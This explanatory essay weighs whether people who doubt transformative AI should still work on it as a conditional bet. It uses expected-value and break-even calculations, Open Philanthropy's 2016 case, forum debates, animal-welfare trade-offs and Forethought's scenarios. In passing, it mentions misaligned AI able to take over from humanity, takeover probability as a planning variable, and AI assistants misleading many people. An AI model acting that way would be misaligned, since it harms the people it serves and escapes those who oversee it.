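# Working on transformative AI while doubting that it will come: the case for a conditional bet

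## The question and its terms

Some people who study how society should prepare for very powerful AI think that such AI probably will not come, or will come too late for their work to matter. They do the work anyway, as a bet that succeeds only if they are wrong. Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, put the idea in one sentence in October 2025. According to its *About us* page, Forethought studies how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, meaning AI much more capable than people.

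Vaintrob wrote a personal case for applying to Forethought's open research roles, and the comments turned to people who do not expect AI to change the world much. Vaintrob guessed that projects that assume it won't would make little sense at Forethought, but added that even if they thought this assumption was probably right, they might still fit there if they were willing to see the work as "a bet on the worlds in which AI is transformative".

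Vaintrob offered no argument for this. This report calls such work a conditional bet, meaning that someone chooses it for its value if a hypothesis is true, without having to think the hypothesis is probable. Whether such a bet makes sense depends on elementary probability, what "transformative" means, and what exactly the person doubts.

### Credence, expected value and conditional probability

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim. A homeowner might have a credence of 1 in 400 that their house will burn down this year. This homeowner believes, in the ordinary sense of the word, that there will be no fire, but it is still normal for them to buy fire insurance.

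Expected value explains why insuring a house against an unlikely fire can make sense. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a house is worth $400,000 and has a 1-in-400 chance of burning down each year, the expected loss is $1,000 a year. A policy with a $1,300 premium therefore loses the homeowner money on average, as it must if the insurer is to stay in business. But losing a house all at once does more harm than its price suggests. If the homeowner counts that loss as twice as bad as the dollar figure, the policy removes an expected harm equivalent to $2,000 and is well worth $1,300. Expected value should therefore be calculated in terms of whatever the person cares about, which need not be money.

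A conditional probability is the probability of one thing supposing that another is true. For example, the chance of a house fire may be 1 in 400, while the chance that the homeowner's insurance pays out, supposing a fire, is 95%. The chance of a fire matters in deciding whether to buy insurance, but a homeowner choosing between two policies at the same price can ignore it and compare only how well each would do if the house burned.

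A homeowner who supposes that their house will burn down should also change what else they expect. Houses burn more often in dry summers, when neighbours' houses burn too and every builder in the district is busy. Rebuilding after a fire will therefore probably cost more than it would today, and a homeowner who imagines the present world with one fire added will buy too little cover. A researcher who bets on transformative AI could make the same mistake. They should suppose the kind of world that would produce such AI, which may differ from the present one in many other ways.

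In symbols, let *p* be a person's credence that transformative AI will come. The expected value of a project is then

*p* × (its value if transformative AI comes) + (1 − *p*) × (its value if not).

For a pure conditional bet the second value is zero, or slightly negative once one counts the researcher's time.

The philosopher Toby Ord discusses two decisions under uncertainty in *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay published by Forethought. In the first, a mayor hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because the experts find that outcome credible too. Ord objects that uncertainty does not entitle anyone to pick a favourite among the credible outcomes and plan for that one alone. The second decision is whether to write a book. Ord thinks a book needs about five years to have real impact, and puts the chance of transformative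 AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by a fifth. Writing the book is a bet against early arrival, but the arithmetic is the same for a bet on it. Neither decision should be made by treating the more likely outcome as certain.

The comparison with insurance fails in one respect, because the person making this bet has to guess both the probability that transformative AI will arrive and the value of a research paper if it does. Insurers have long records of fires and contracts that fix what they will pay, but there is no such record or contract for transformative AI.

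### What counts as transformative

The term "transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He roughly defines it as AI that brings on a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition doesn't refer to minds, so a system could lack many human abilities and still qualify, for example by greatly speeding up a few sciences. According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), this is why other scholars adopted the term.

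Since so much here depends on judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that drives a transition of that size.
- It can perform, for about what it would cost to employ people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages.
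- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The jobs-and-wages test uses a list of tasks fixed in 2016, which keeps its threshold from moving. Automating a task makes it cheap, and people move on to other tasks, so a test based on whatever is economically valuable at the time would keep getting harder to meet. The jobs-and-wages test concerns what AI can do, while the rough definition concerns what AI has brought about, and a long time might separate the two. Karnofsky granted that neither definition strictly implies the other.

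Open Philanthropy later found that most people who encountered the definition of transformative AI mistook it for something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk. To show how large the first industrial revolution was, it charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed that revolution is far larger than anything else on the chart, including the Black Death, both world wars, and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. Electrification was part of the second, so AI that changed this century as much as electricity changed the last would fall well short of the definition.

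Ord sets the bar at "civilisational changes", such as AI becoming able to take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), making half of all people permanently unemployable, or doubling the global rate of technological progress. Ord chose this threshold because most plans need to produce results before changes that large disrupt whatever is unfinished. Ord accepts that the threshold is vague, but it is still useful for planning, just as hikers can prepare for walking in cloud without agreeing on exactly where the cloud begins.

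The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the normal technology view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread over decades and to stay under human control. They use "normal" to include transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet.

Whether Narayanan and Kapoor count as doubters depends on the definition. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) called AI a transformative technology "on the scale of the industrial revolution" and added, "We're not AI skeptics." This nearly repeats Karnofsky's rough definition, so he is not a doubter by that definition. Yet in November 2025 he and Kapoor had signed a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. That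 statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), says Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual growth, like that from electricity or the internet, with no radical break in history. They are therefore doubters by the standard of Open Philanthropy's chart. They also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, which is hard to reconcile with Ord's example of mass permanent unemployment. But they grant in the same statement that AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, so even on their view it might one day meet Karnofsky's jobs-and-wages test.

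Two people can therefore disagree about whether "transformative AI" is coming while expecting much the same future. From here on, the term means AI that changes civilisation about as much as the first industrial revolution did. A doubter is someone who thinks such AI is unlikely to arrive, either at all or within the period their own work could affect.

### Four doubts

People doubt different things about transformative AI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues separately against the theses that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible. Separating them is right because a person can hold any one without the others.

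**That such AI is possible.** Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to doubting this when they write about superintelligence, which they consider "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined" (*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, 2025). They argue that intelligence is not a quantity on a single scale that a machine could simply have more of, and that people who use AI also gain from its advances. But they accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and since transformative AI need not be superintelligent, their argument leaves it possible. They are not certain even about superintelligence. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and think this more likely if AI ever comes to improve itself recursively. This matters because the bet is worthless, however high the stakes, to someone whose credence in transformative AI is exactly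 zero.

**That it comes soon.** "Soon" has to mean soon enough for the work in question. A policy memo may be useful for a year, a new academic field for several decades. Doubt about early arrival can even favour some projects. Ord lists founding organisations, foundational research and training students among those that do best when there is more time. A person whose median date is 2060 might therefore have good reason to work on transformative AI now, though not on projects that assume it will arrive next year.

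Narayanan and Kapoor doubt most firmly that transformative AI would spread fast. They cite the economic historian Paul David's account of electrification, in which dynamos barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central generating station. The gains came only once factory owners had redesigned their buildings and reorganised work around the new power source. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still hold that the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. Impressive new models are weak evidence against this view, because it never predicted that capabilities would stall.

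However, AI could spread slowly and still be transformative. The industrial revolution took generations. Open Philanthropy explicitly allows for this. It worries that developments in the next few decades might lock in a change whose effects come later, much as the eventual effects of industrialisation may have been all but guaranteed by 1810. Someone who expects slow spread might even conclude that people will have more chances to steer the result, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own policy argument starts from roughly that point.

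**That anyone's work now could affect the outcome.** This doubt lowers the value the work would have if transformative AI did come, whereas doubts about possibility, timing and speed mostly lower the credence that it will come within the relevant period. In the insurance case, it corresponds to suspecting that the fire would also bankrupt the insurer, so that the policy would not pay out.

People often conflate when transformative AI will come with whether they can influence it. Karnofsky quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about AI turning evil to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and called the prospect "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". Ng's explanation joins a claim about timing, that the prospect is far away, to a claim about influence, that he doesn't know how to work on it. The claim about influence could be true even of something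 due next year.

It could also be false of something distant, or true for reasons unrelated to distance. Vaintrob's *Which questions can't we punt?*, posted in February 2026, assumes that AI-driven change is likely to be important but concludes that much current research on it may be wasted. The essay argues that AI assistance will at some point multiply humanity's capacity for strategic research. Questions that can wait until then should wait, it argues, because a hundred times as much work will far exceed what a few people can do today. It roughly estimates that capacity will reach that hundredfold level in five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15.

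A commenter on the essay gave a numerical example of this. There is a 50% chance that a question later receives more than a hundred times as much work, which leaves today's contribution with under 1% of its value, and a 50% chance that it receives no appreciable extra work. The expected value of working on the question now then falls by about half. If the chance of the extra work is 90%, the expected value falls by about 90%. The commenter concluded that such questions should be marked down but not ruled out, since a person's best project is quite often more than twice as good as the next best.

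Another participant replied that a discount may be the wrong way to think about it. If the work matters only where AI assistance fails to arrive in time, the researcher should assume that it fails and ask how much difference the work would then make. Leverage is the difference a given effort makes in a scenario, supposing that the scenario happens. The participant left open whether leverage is higher with timely AI assistance or without it, but the reasoning is the same as in the conditional bet, applied here by people who already expect transformative AI.

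Doubt about whether transformative AI will come is separate from doubt about whether one's work would make a difference, so a doubter can have more reason to do the work than a believer. Suppose one researcher thinks transformative AI has only a 10% chance of coming, but that if it does, a year's work would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting some disaster. The overall chance that the work averts the disaster is then 1 in 10,000. A second researcher is 90% sure that transformative AI is coming but sees only a 1 in 100,000 chance of making that difference, which gives an overall chance of about 1 in 111,000. If both care equally about the disaster, the doubter has about 11 times as much reason to do the work. These figures are invented, and real people would struggle to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base a career on the calculation.

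Three questions follow. The first is whether the bet is rational, given that the doubter's credence in transformative AI may be small and their influence is hard to estimate. The second is which projects the bet favours, since the work that is best if AI transforms the world may be useless or harmful if it does not. The third is whether organisations that study transformative AI should hire people who doubt it will come. Even if the bet is rational, a doubter might be a bad hire, because they might work half-heartedly or keep disputing premises that their colleagues need to take as given. A doubter might also be worth hiring for reasons unconnected with the bet, such as noticing mistakes that colleagues who all expect the same future would miss.

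## Expected value: how likely transformative AI must be for the work to pay

A researcher who turns down AI work will spend the time on another project, which also has value. Whether the bet makes sense therefore depends on how the two projects compare, both if transformative AI comes and if it does not.

### The break-even probability

Let *a* be the value of the AI project if transformative AI comes, and *b* its value if not. Let *c* and *d* be the values of the person's best alternative in the same two cases. With a credence of *p* in transformative AI, the AI project has more expected value when

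*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Moving everything that depends on transformative AI to the left, and everything that depends on its absence to the right, gives

*p*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*).

The left side is what the person expects to gain by choosing the AI project, and the right side is what they expect to give up in case the AI disappoints. Solving for *p* gives the break-even probability, the credence above which the AI project is the better choice:

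*p* > (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)).

This assumes that the AI project is better than the alternative if transformative AI comes (*a* > *c*) and worse if it doesn't (*d* > *b*). If one of the two is better in both cases, it is the right choice however likely transformative AI is.

Suppose that a researcher could do 100 units of good with an AI project if transformative AI comes, and none otherwise. Their alternative is malaria research, which would do 10 units of good if transformative AI doesn't come but only 5 if it does, because AI would soon have made the same discoveries. The break-even probability is 10 / (95 + 10), or about 9.5%. A researcher who gives transformative AI a 15% chance thinks it probably won't come, but the AI project still has an expected value of 15 units, compared with 9.25 for the malaria research.

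Suppose the AI project would do harm if transformative AI never came, perhaps by persuading a government to pass a burdensome law against a nonexistent danger. If *b* is −5, the threshold rises to 15 / (95 + 15), or about 13.6%. Someone with a credence of 12% should then refuse the bet, although they should have taken the original one.

The table shows what happens when one number in the original example changes and the others stay put.

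| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None (*a* = 100, *b* = 0, *c* = 5, *d* = 10) | 9.5% |
| *a* = 1,000 | 1.0% |
| *a* = 10 | 66.7% |
| *b* = −5 | 13.6% |
| *b* = 5 | 5.0% |
| *c* = 10 | 10.0% |
| *d* = 20 | 17.4% |

A one-unit change in *b* or *d* moves the threshold most. Raising *d* by one unit raises the threshold by about 0.85 percentage points, while lowering *a* by one unit raises it by about 0.09. But people usually have a fair idea of what their ordinary work achieves, whereas an honest estimate of *a* could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and over that range the threshold runs from 1% to 67%. In practice, then, *a* affects the threshold most, and whether the chance of transformative AI is 5% or 15% may matter less than the value of *a*.

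In terms of odds, someone with a credence of 10% should take the bet only if *a* − *c* is more than nine times *d* − *b*. At 1%, it has to be more than 99 times as large.

### What one more person adds

The value *a* is the difference between what happens if this person does the work and what happens if they don't. Transformative AI could decide whether civilisation survives, but one person's contribution to that outcome may still be small, so the size of the problem alone doesn't make *a* enormous or the threshold practically zero.

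Suppose that averting some AI disaster is worth a million units, and that one researcher's career would raise the chance of averting it from 40% to 40.01%. Then *a* is a million times 0.0001, which is 100. If the researcher used the full million for *a* instead, the threshold would be about 1 in 100,000. It would also be the same for everyone else, including people who would be useless at the job, which suggests that the calculation is wrong. The alternative should be valued in the same way, so a malaria researcher should count only their own contribution to ending malaria.

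Much depends on how many people already do the work. In a neglected field the newcomer can take up an important question that nobody has touched, but later arrivals find the best questions taken. A simple model of diminishing returns has the total value of a field's work grow with the logarithm of the number of people in it, so that the value of adding one person is inversely proportional to that number. If *a* is 100 when the field has 100 people, it is 50 when the field has 200, and the threshold goes from 9.5% to 18%. With 1,000 people, *a* is 10 and the threshold is 67%. So a bet that was good for an early doubter could be bad for a later one with the same credence and the same talents. (The model is crude. Very small fields can have increasing returns for a while, because researchers need colleagues to argue with.)

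The value of taking an existing job also depends on who would have had it otherwise. If the runner-up would have done the AI job 80% as well, the new hire adds only 20 units instead of 100, plus whatever good the runner-up now does elsewhere. If we ignore the good done elsewhere, the threshold rises to 40%. A fair comparison makes the same deduction for the malaria job. If its runner-up would also do the job 80% as well, all four values shrink by the same factor and the threshold returns to 9.5%.

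Personal fit can then make AI work the better bet for one person but not for another who agrees about everything else. Two doubters might both put the chance of transformative AI at 15% and have the same malaria research job as their alternative. One is well suited to AI work, with *a* at 100. The other finds it dull and lacks the training, so *a* is 40. AI work is the better bet for the first, whose break-even probability is 9.5%, but not for the second, whose break-even probability is about 22%. The second doubter's AI project would be worth 6 units in expectation, compared with 9.25 for malaria research.

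Being very good at other work also raises the threshold. If the well-suited doubter were also an outstanding malaria researcher, with *c* at 15 and *d* at 30, their threshold would be 26%, and they should stay in malaria research.

### Open Philanthropy's bet in 2016

Open Philanthropy made this kind of bet as an institution in 2016, when Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that it would place a larger "bet" on AI that year than on any of its other focus areas. The bet consisted mostly of senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. He called it "a risk worth taking" and did not base it on confidence in how the future would go.

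Karnofsky based the argument on his estimate that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He was fairly confident, though not highly confident, that the most thorough possible investigation would produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would produce one of at least 1%. Both figures are minimums, so they allow for transformative AI being probable, but the case for working on it did not require that. Open Philanthropy later restated the claim as at least a 10% chance by 2036 and described it as "very contentious".

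Karnofsky then went through the three criteria that Open Philanthropy used for every cause: importance, neglectedness and tractability (whether anyone can make progress). On importance, he thought the stakes were much higher than in any area of US policy the organisation had taken on, and that this more than made up for a 90% chance that the work would be irrelevant for the next 20 years. This was a strong claim, because Open Philanthropy's policy programme already considered reforms that might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

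High stakes alone could not justify the work. At a 10% chance of transformative AI, a grant-maker's extra effort is worthwhile only if it gains more than nine times as much when transformative AI comes as it gives up when it doesn't. Karnofsky put no number on either quantity, but his remarks on neglectedness and tractability informally addressed part of this comparison. On neglectedness, he found a large and growing field of AI research but only a few organisations devoted to reducing the risks, with little overlap between their staff and mainstream AI researchers. This suggested that extra money and time would achieve a lot.

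Tractability had been his biggest reservation for years. He thought transformative AI could quite plausibly be more than a century away, and he gave weight to the argument that by then methods would have changed so much that today's technical research would be irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because he had learned of more research problems that seemed worth solving whatever the date, and partly because the argument is much weaker if transformative AI arrives within 20 years. He was right to consider that case separately. If the technology comes soon, it will probably resemble what researchers can already study, so their work is worth more in that case than an average over all possible dates would suggest.

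Karnofsky also thought the work could easily do harm. Talk of AI risk had already contributed to exaggerated media coverage, which might lead to premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the subject. In the formula, he was worried that *b* might be negative. His remedies were to consult leading researchers before making large grants and to prefer work that would be useful in many scenarios. He saw the programme's potential to help with nearer developments, such as self-driving cars and surveillance, as a benefit, but still expected most of its importance to come from transformative AI.

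The 10% figure was not a break-even probability. Karnofsky wrote that AI would still have been a focus area, but with a lower priority, if he had thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible. Part of the reason is that philanthropy can help a field grow for decades before anyone needs it.

Karnofsky tried to find people who would tell him he was wrong. Open Philanthropy asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers, making a particular effort to reach sceptics, and had held 25 when he wrote. It met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected. This is limited evidence, because a few prominent researchers who he thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who talked had not spent much time on the question. He listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

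### Whether a 10% chance is enough

The same figure came up nine years later in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Bouchard (2025) argued in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* that investment in AI was very probably a bubble, and that when it burst the movement should rethink its belief in imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Bouchard accepted that AGI was possible and would probably come eventually, but thought it was a long way off.

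The post cited as evidence a survey in which 76% of AI researchers called it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. A forum user called Mjreard replied that most of these experts could still think the chance was 10% or more, which would be "more than enough to justify EA efforts here". Mjreard added that effective altruism had only a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year, so it was reasonable to bet them on something so important that no one else was working on effectively.

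The survey can't support so strong a conclusion. It covered whether current approaches would lead to AGI if scaled up, but not whether AGI would arrive in a particular decade or by another route. Another commenter, David Mathers, pointed out that people mean very different percentages by "unlikely", but agreed that even a fairly low probability would be well worth worrying about.

Another objection, from a commenter called Arepo, was that even at 10% the conclusion "could be dangerously wrong", because money spent on AI safety might otherwise have gone to nuclear disarmament or better international relations. Mjreard answered that the calculation already included this. Spending on AI safety loses some good that the money could have done elsewhere in the 90% of cases where transformative AI doesn't come this decade, and spending on disarmament does the same in the other 10%. Comparing the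 two expected values accounts for both losses.

Mjreard was right about the method, but the exchange had supplied only one of the numbers it needs. Arepo's next reply listed others: the chance that transformative AI comes after this decade, the yearly risk of other catastrophes, and how bad those catastrophes would be in the long run. Arepo thought the movement was probably spending too much on AI if the yearly risk is 1–2%, as the more pessimistic estimates suggest, and a collapse of civilisation would be nearly half as bad as extinction. Over a decade, that risk adds up to between 10% and 18%, so a catastrophe unrelated to AI would be at least about as likely as the arrival of transformative AI on Mjreard's figure. A late arrival would also leave more years in which some other disaster could strike first.

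Still, Arepo's numbers measure the size of the problems, not what an extra million dollars would do about them. Even if nuclear war is the more likely disaster, AI could still be the better place for the money if a few hundred people can make more difference to it. It is also possible that AI is the more likely disaster but the money would do more good if spent on preventing nuclear war.

David T, another commenter, pointed out that successful AI safety work might do harm. Suppose campaigners persuade an elected government to pause AI development, but the AI would never have become dangerous and would have helped economic growth and medical research. The loss is then much larger than the campaign's budget. If *b* were −20 in the earlier example, the break-even probability would be 24%, and a 10% chance of transformative AI would be far too low to justify the campaign.

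David T also noted that people who want AI to go well back projects that work against each other. Some donated to a charity that turned into a commercial AI developer, and others donate to lobbyists who want to stop such developers. It is hard to see how both could have been good ideas, and both may have been mistakes. This bears on *a*, because a project that makes the arrival of transformative AI more dangerous has negative value in the case it is meant for, so no credence, however high, would justify it. "EA efforts" include projects too different to share a single threshold.

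Justifying a movement's whole budget is also different from justifying the next person or dollar. With diminishing returns, a 10% chance of transformative AI may have justified the first hundred people in a field but not the next one. A community should therefore usually split its effort. Suppose that AI work matters only if transformative AI comes, that other work matters only if it doesn't, and that both have the logarithmic returns described earlier. If the two kinds of work are equally important in the cases where they matter, a community with a credence of 10% should put a tenth of its effort into AI. If AI work is nine times as important, it should put in half. So the 10% figure is compatible with a small programme and with a very large one, and Mjreard's opponents could accept it without accepting the present level of spending.

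### The same bet in reverse

The formula applies equally to work that is useful only if transformative AI fails to arrive, so a person who thinks transformative AI likely can still have good reason to do such work. *Sentient Welfare Across Three Futures*, an essay about helping non-human beings, points out that anyone who pursues a strategy is "making an implicit bet on which future" they will find themselves in.

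Suppose an animal advocate is 80% sure that transformative AI is coming. They could campaign for better conditions on farms, which would do 20 units of good in an ordinary future and nothing in a transformed one. Or they could try to get AI companies to give their systems more concern for animals. They doubt this would have much lasting effect, so they value it at 2 units if transformative AI comes and nothing otherwise. The campaign is worth 4 units in expectation and the AI work 1.6. The AI work would be the better choice only if the advocate were more than about 91% sure of transformative AI.

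Animal advocates have argued about this among themselves and with people in AI safety. *AI probably won’t make factory farms obsolete*, a post that drew comments from both groups, estimates an 80% chance that transformative AI would make it possible to grow meat from cells, and a 40% chance that such meat would then become most of what people eat. Multiplying the two gives a 32% chance that AI ends factory farming. One commenter familiar with AI safety circles objected that most people there expect a much stranger future in which, even if things go well, humans as we know them are no longer a major force.

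The post's author replied by asking: if only people who work directly on AI can influence such a future, shouldn't everyone else act as if it weren't going to happen?

The commenter answered no, because animal advocates can switch to working on AI. The commenter cited the Midas Project, which a former animal-welfare campaigner founded to bring the tactics of corporate campaigns to AI safety. But the commenter also saw "a decent chance that AI won't actually be very transformative", or at least not soon, and thought it reasonable for people to bet their careers on that.

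The author argues that if nothing an advocate can do would make a difference in a transformed world, then *a* and *c* are both zero, and the advocate should choose whatever does most good in an ordinary world, however unlikely that world is. The argument is valid, but its premise is false for an advocate who has the skills to do useful AI work, because for them *a* is above zero. Acting as if transformative AI won't come is then a mistake unless the comparison of expected values favors it.

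The value of this work also depends on how much good AI would do without any help. One commenter reported that people outside animal welfare tend to be almost certain that transformative AI would end factory farming. If they are right, the stakes for animals in that future are immense, but an advocate can add almost nothing to it, which is a reason to focus on helping animals before transformative AI arrives.

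In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West (2025) reach a similar position despite thinking that transformative AI is likely. They expect little about the world to be the same by around 2035. After about two days' work on the question, they still tentatively conclude that the animal welfare movement should not change radically yet. They are sceptical of most speculative projects to help animals after the transformation, because it is so hard to tell whether the effects would be good or bad. They acknowledge that work aimed at a world much like today's may amount to a bet on slower or less transformative AI.

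Vaintrob and West do want advocates to discount such work. A promise by McDonald's to buy cage-free eggs is unlikely to mean much after AI has remade the economy, so they would count only the suffering it prevents before then. One cost-effectiveness analysis of a Polish animal charity estimated that corporate promises stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Vaintrob and West sketch an alternative estimate that allows for AI, which they don't strongly endorse, with a median of 9. Nine years of better conditions for hens is still worth having, but the shorter period favours campaigns that work fast. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* likewise recommends that anyone who thinks the course of AI is impossible to predict or influence should drop slow legislative efforts in favour of quick, well-tested work, such as helping shrimp farmers adopt more humane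 slaughter.

People who bet against transformative AI, like those who bet on it, have to imagine the world in which they would be right. Vaintrob and West give the example of someone who thinks a large nuclear war is the most likely reason for AI progress to stall. Such a war might also wreck animal advocacy, in which case *d* is much lower than it would be if present conditions continued.

If decades of campaigning have persuaded few people to stop eating meat, an advocate might instead judge that ordinary futures offer little hope for animals. Their *d* would then be small, and even a modest credence in transformative AI could make AI work the better bet.

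People too often put convenient values into these calculations. A commenter on *AI probably won’t make factory farms obsolete* who works on animal welfare gave as one reason for the disagreement that animal advocates have "some bias to think our work is still important". AI researchers have the same motive to overestimate *a*, and a better forecast of transformative AI would not correct that bias.

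## Scenario analysis: which transformative-AI futures to plan for

The break-even formula uses a single number for the value of an AI project if transformative AI comes, which is an average over very different futures. Transformative AI might come in 2028 from a company that already leads the field, or in 2060 from methods nobody has thought of yet. A project that prepares people well for the first could be useless in the second. Doubters therefore have to ask which of these futures is likely if their doubt turns out to be wrong.

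### Supposing that one is wrong

Suppose a doubter gives transformative AI a 10% chance, made up of a 2% chance that it comes soon by present methods and an 8% chance that it comes later by new ones. Dividing each figure by the total, the doubter should think that transformative AI, if it does come, is 20% likely to come soon and 80% likely to come later. For a believer who gives 60% to the early case and 20% to the late one, the same calculation gives 75% and 25%.

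Both are choosing between writing safety tests for the language models that companies sell today and training young researchers in skills that would be useful with any kind of AI. They agree on what each project would achieve in each case.

| Project | Value if AI comes soon | Value if it comes later | Doubter's average | Believer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | 100 | 10 | 28 | 77.5 |
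| Training researchers | 20 | 60 | 52 | 30 |

Writing tests is a better choice than training researchers if the probability that transformative AI comes early, given that it comes at all, is more than about 38%. The believer should therefore write tests, while the doubter should train researchers.

A doubter could easily get this wrong. If they join an organisation full of believers and ask what to work on, their colleagues will recommend what is best on a 75/25 split. That advice is right for the believers, but a doubter who follows it loses nearly half the value of the bet.

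The doubter's split is sensitive to small changes in the credences. If they were 4% and 6% instead of 2% and 8%, the split would be 40/60 and the tests would come out slightly ahead. Few people can tell 2% from 4% by introspection. The same two-point shift moves the believer only from 75% to 77.5%.

Doubters can choose scenarios better by asking why they doubt. Someone who thinks language models will never reason reliably should expect that, if transformative AI comes anyway, either they were wrong about language models or somebody found another method. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, think self-improving AI is the most likely way for their thesis to fail. Someone who shares their view should therefore plan for being wrong by giving extra weight to futures in which AI improves rapidly inside a few companies while the rest of the economy has barely changed.

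Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) calls this path a "silent intelligence explosion", an intelligence explosion being a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Superintelligence would then arrive in a world much like today's, so it would be especially important to prepare to automate safety research. Forethought contrasts this with two other paths:

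- In a "turbocharged economy", AI agents drive growth in many industries first. People learn by trial and error to manage agents of roughly human ability, and by the time AGI arrives, different groups may hold power. Useful work now would include legal and technical frameworks for such agents.
- In "epistemics first", people build AI into the ways they find information, make decisions and coordinate. Ambitious international plans that look hopeless today might then become feasible, but AI assistants might also mislead a great many people.

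Forethought argues that anyone who looks only at AGI is implicitly betting on the silent path. It doesn't think this bet is clearly wrong, but finds the case for it weak, partly because technology rarely advances in large jumps and partly because today's systems already seem close to ones that could transform parts of the economy. Many doubters would agree that large jumps are rare, and may doubt transformative AI for that reason. If transformative AI comes anyway, this belief is one of those most likely to have been wrong, so someone who doubts for that reason might reasonably put more weight on the silent path than Forethought does.

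### What a good outcome is worth on different dates

Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor compared three arrival dates for fully automated AI research and development in the Forethought research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026). Such automation could come before transformative AI as defined here. MacAskill and Taylor asked only how much leverage each date offers, not how likely it is, so a doubter can combine their reasoning with quite different credences.

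If automation comes by the end of 2027, they expect one of today's leading American companies to achieve it, in a world that has adopted little AI outside software. Progress would be very fast, with a higher risk that one company or government gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. If it comes by the end of 2035, AI would have had a decade to spread, and China might well be ahead. If it comes by the end of 2045, China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation would probably be slower.

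MacAskill and Taylor then separate two ways of improving the long-term future. Let *q* be the probability of avoiding an AI takeover and *v* the value of the future if there is no takeover. If a future after a takeover is worth nothing, the expected value of the future is *q* × *v*. Reducing takeover risk raises *q*, while improving the future in other ways, for instance by preventing a coup carried out with AI, raises *v*. A given increase in either is worth more when the other is higher.

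If an early transition would probably go badly in other respects, *v* is low, and preventing a takeover achieves less. People often argue that early arrival offers the most leverage because the risk of takeover is greater and fewer people will have worked on reducing it, but that argument is only about how much anyone can change *q*.

MacAskill and Taylor each estimated *v* by guessing four probabilities and multiplying them. Each probability is conditional on there being no takeover and on the problems in the rows above it having been avoided.

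| Chance of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Empowering people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

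"Extreme" here means that fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. "Reflection" means working out what is worth wanting, which people might cut short by locking in their values too early.

The future is 29% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario on Taylor's figures, and 54% more valuable on MacAskill's. They summarise this as 30–50%. Their estimates of how good the future will be differ by a factor of about five, but they disagree much less about how the two dates compare.

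They name concentration of power as the main thing that makes early arrival worse. In their table, however, concentration of power and other catastrophes together account for only 4–6% of extra value in 2035. Most of the headline difference comes from the rows on values and reflection, which add 25% on Taylor's figures and 47% on MacAskill's. (Milder concentration of power is part of their reason for the row on values.) These two rows are also the ones they can defend least. Taylor calls the numbers in both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about reflection.

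They also find 2035 better than 2045, by 93% and 58% respectively, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence later. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, but the note gives 0.14. Using 0.16 lowers the 93% to about 75%, so 2035 is still better.

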